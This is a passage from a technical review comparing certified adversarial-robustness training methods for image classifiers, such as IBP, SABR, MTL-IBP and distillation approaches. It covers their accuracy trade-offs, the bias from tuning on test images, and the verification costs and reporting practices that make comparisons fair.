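At the two small radii, SABR has the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the best MTL-IBP network has 1.81 points more certified accuracy than the best SABR network and 0.86 points less standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP leads in certified accuracy by only 0.12 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, so the two methods are effectively tied there when certified accuracy is the priority.

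Even these fronts may not be the best the methods can do, because some hyperparameters reached the lower limit of the search. On TinyImageNet, both MTL-IBP networks use the lowest mixing weight allowed, α = 0.001, and SABR's box ratio λ also reached its lower limit.

CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, improved most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy in CTBENCH to 76.33% and 60.94% in the wider search. Part of the gain may come from leaving out loss fusion, which saves computation by bounding the loss directly instead of each margin. SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy fell from 8.87 points in the original papers to 3.55 points between the best networks on the two fronts. Its lead over IBP fell only from 9.99 to 8.50 points.

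### Stalled progress at 8/255

At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the joint front, the set of networks from any method that no other network dominates in standard and certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP have the networks with the highest standard accuracy. SABR's most accurate network, with 59.12% standard and 28.68% certified accuracy, is worse on both measures than a CROWN-IBP network with 61.43% and 28.72%. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.39 points above IBP's.

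Another retuned IBP network has 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, almost the same as SABR's original 2022 result of 52.38% and 35.13%. Tuning the older method is therefore enough to match what then looked like an advance. The newer methods have also improved since, and they still have higher standard accuracy at about the same certified accuracy. One MTL-IBP network reaches 54.18% and 35.27%, while the IBP network with 35.35% certified accuracy has only 50.98% standard accuracy.

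The retuned IBP mixes the ordinary loss into IBP training, though, as Gowal and colleagues did. Later papers often dropped this loss, but Kaulen and colleagues restored it and let the search choose its starting weight and the fraction of that weight left at the end. If the end values in their appendix are these fractions, the ordinary loss keeps about 72%, 50% and 46% of the weight in the three IBP networks in the table.

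This version of IBP is effectively a weighted sum like those described earlier, but it uses the original image instead of an attacked one. CC-IBP without its attack reached a similar result at this radius, with 57.95% standard and 33.21% certified accuracy. So at 8/255, mixing a bound with a less demanding loss seems to matter more than the attack does.

Kaulen and colleagues also measured the area covered by each front, meaning all the pairs of accuracies that some network on the front equals or beats. At 8/255, IBP covers the largest area, 0.213, compared with 0.203 for MTL-IBP and 0.194 for SABR. At 2/255, it covers the smallest, 0.399, compared with 0.482 for MTL-IBP and 0.475 for SABR. These areas use the fast bounds from the search, which favour IBP, and IBP's area at 8/255 also benefits from its higher standard accuracies.

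On MNIST at 0.3 the four methods are even closer. A retuned IBP network certifies 94.00% of images, slightly more than the other three methods in the same study. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark and advise against reading much into small improvements.

### Tuning on the test images

Researchers commonly choose a method's settings by its accuracy on the test images and then report accuracy on the same images. This inflates the result because the best-scoring settings score highest partly by chance. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and their measured accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best-scoring one will look about 0.75 points better than it is.

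Kaulen and colleagues also tuned on the test set for comparability, although they call the practice clearly problematic. To measure its effect, they set aside a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the search using accuracy on those images, and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255 and most of the time at 8/255. Some of the difference could come from having fewer training images, if the final networks never trained on the held-out fifth.

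Tuning on the test set overstates the share of new images that the verifier could certify, although each certificate remains valid because it is a proof about one image. Such tuning also distorts comparisons when one method gets more of it than another. The main study gave every method the same number of trials, so its rankings are probably more reliable than its exact scores.

Random seeds cause a similar problem. The search trained each configuration only once, so a lucky run could put a configuration on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the 2/255 configurations with three seeds each, the averages no longer formed a front because some configurations dominated others. They based their threshold for significance on the standard deviations, which reached 0.5 points.

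A different choice, the batch size, probably made the scores too low. Kaulen and colleagues trained on batches of 512 images to use their graphics cards fully, whereas most papers use 128 on CIFAR-10. In their preliminary experiments, larger batches made certified training worse.

### How much verification a comparison needs

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certifying the SABR networks for the front at 2/255 took 1,585 hours, or about six days per network on an H100 graphics card. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 227 hours for SABR and from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP. These figures amount to a six- or sevenfold saving, although Kaulen and colleagues describe it as more than tenfold.

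With the shorter limit of 100 seconds, mostly the same configurations remained on the CIFAR-10 fronts, but their certified accuracies were slightly lower because some proofs need more time. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be about 250 seconds, which cut SABR's verification time from 888 to 445 hours. A short limit is therefore enough to choose between configurations, but certified accuracies obtained with different limits are not directly comparable.

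Shortening the search does more harm. After 50 of the 100 trials per seed, the fronts covered up to 8% less area than at the end. Starting from a good published recipe and varying only the parameter that controls the trade-off takes less compute than the full search. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP this way, trying 20 values of α and keeping De Palma and colleagues' other settings. With fast linear bounds, the resulting front was about as good as the full search's at 8/255, but the full search could beat it at 2/255.

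### What a comparison should report

A fair comparison should report standard and certified accuracy for several networks per method, and tune the older methods with as many trials as the new one. It should state the ranges searched and choose the settings on images outside the test set. When methods differ by less than a percentage point, as they nearly always do at 8/255, it must also give averages and standard deviations over several seeds. Accuracy under attack is useful too, because subtracting certified accuracy from it gives the share of images that the attack fails to break but the verifier can't certify.

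Papers should also report the verifier, its time limit and the number of test images. At a certified accuracy of 35%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images and 2.1 with 500. De Palma certified the CC-Dist teachers on only the first 500 images because branch-and-bound takes so long on adversarially trained networks. That sample is large enough to show that the teachers are much harder to certify than their students, but would be too small to rank two good certified training methods.

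### Recent claims that still need this test

Kaulen and colleagues did not test TAPS, STAPS or the two distillation methods of 2026, CC-Dist and AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues followed the older practice in their main results for AD-CERT. They certified one network per setting with α,β-CROWN and listed its scores beside CTBENCH scores obtained with MN-BaB. On TinyImageNet they also varied α over eight values, which gives part of a Pareto front, but they did not tune the other hyperparameters at each value.

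The next table compares the published distillation results with similar networks trained without a teacher, taken from the SABR and MTL-IBP fronts. Each cell gives standard and certified accuracy.

| Setting | With a teacher | Retuned, without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT: 79.21 / 65.08 | MTL-IBP: 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist: 81.55 / 64.60 | SABR: 81.96 / 64.11 |
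| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT: 53.69 / 35.84 | MTL-IBP: 54.18 / 35.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist: 55.13 / 35.52 | SABR: 54.93 / 34.96 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT: 40.06 / 28.19 | MTL-IBP: 39.80 / 30.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist: 43.78 / 27.88 | SABR: 42.10 / 27.42 |

At 2/255, every difference is below 0.5 points. At 8/255, both distillation methods lead by slightly more than 0.5 points in certified accuracy, but CC-Dist's average over six runs was only 35.05%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP without a teacher has 2.26 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and nearly the same standard accuracy, but CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy than any of the retuned networks.

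The comparison is unfair to the distillation methods in one respect, because the networks without a teacher are the best of 300 trials per method, chosen by their results on the test images. It also doesn't contradict De Palma's finding that a teacher helps when everything else stays the same, which held over six runs per setting and also with a different architecture and activation function. It is still unknown whether a teacher helps once SABR or MTL-IBP has the best available settings. Finding out would require the same search with the teacher included.
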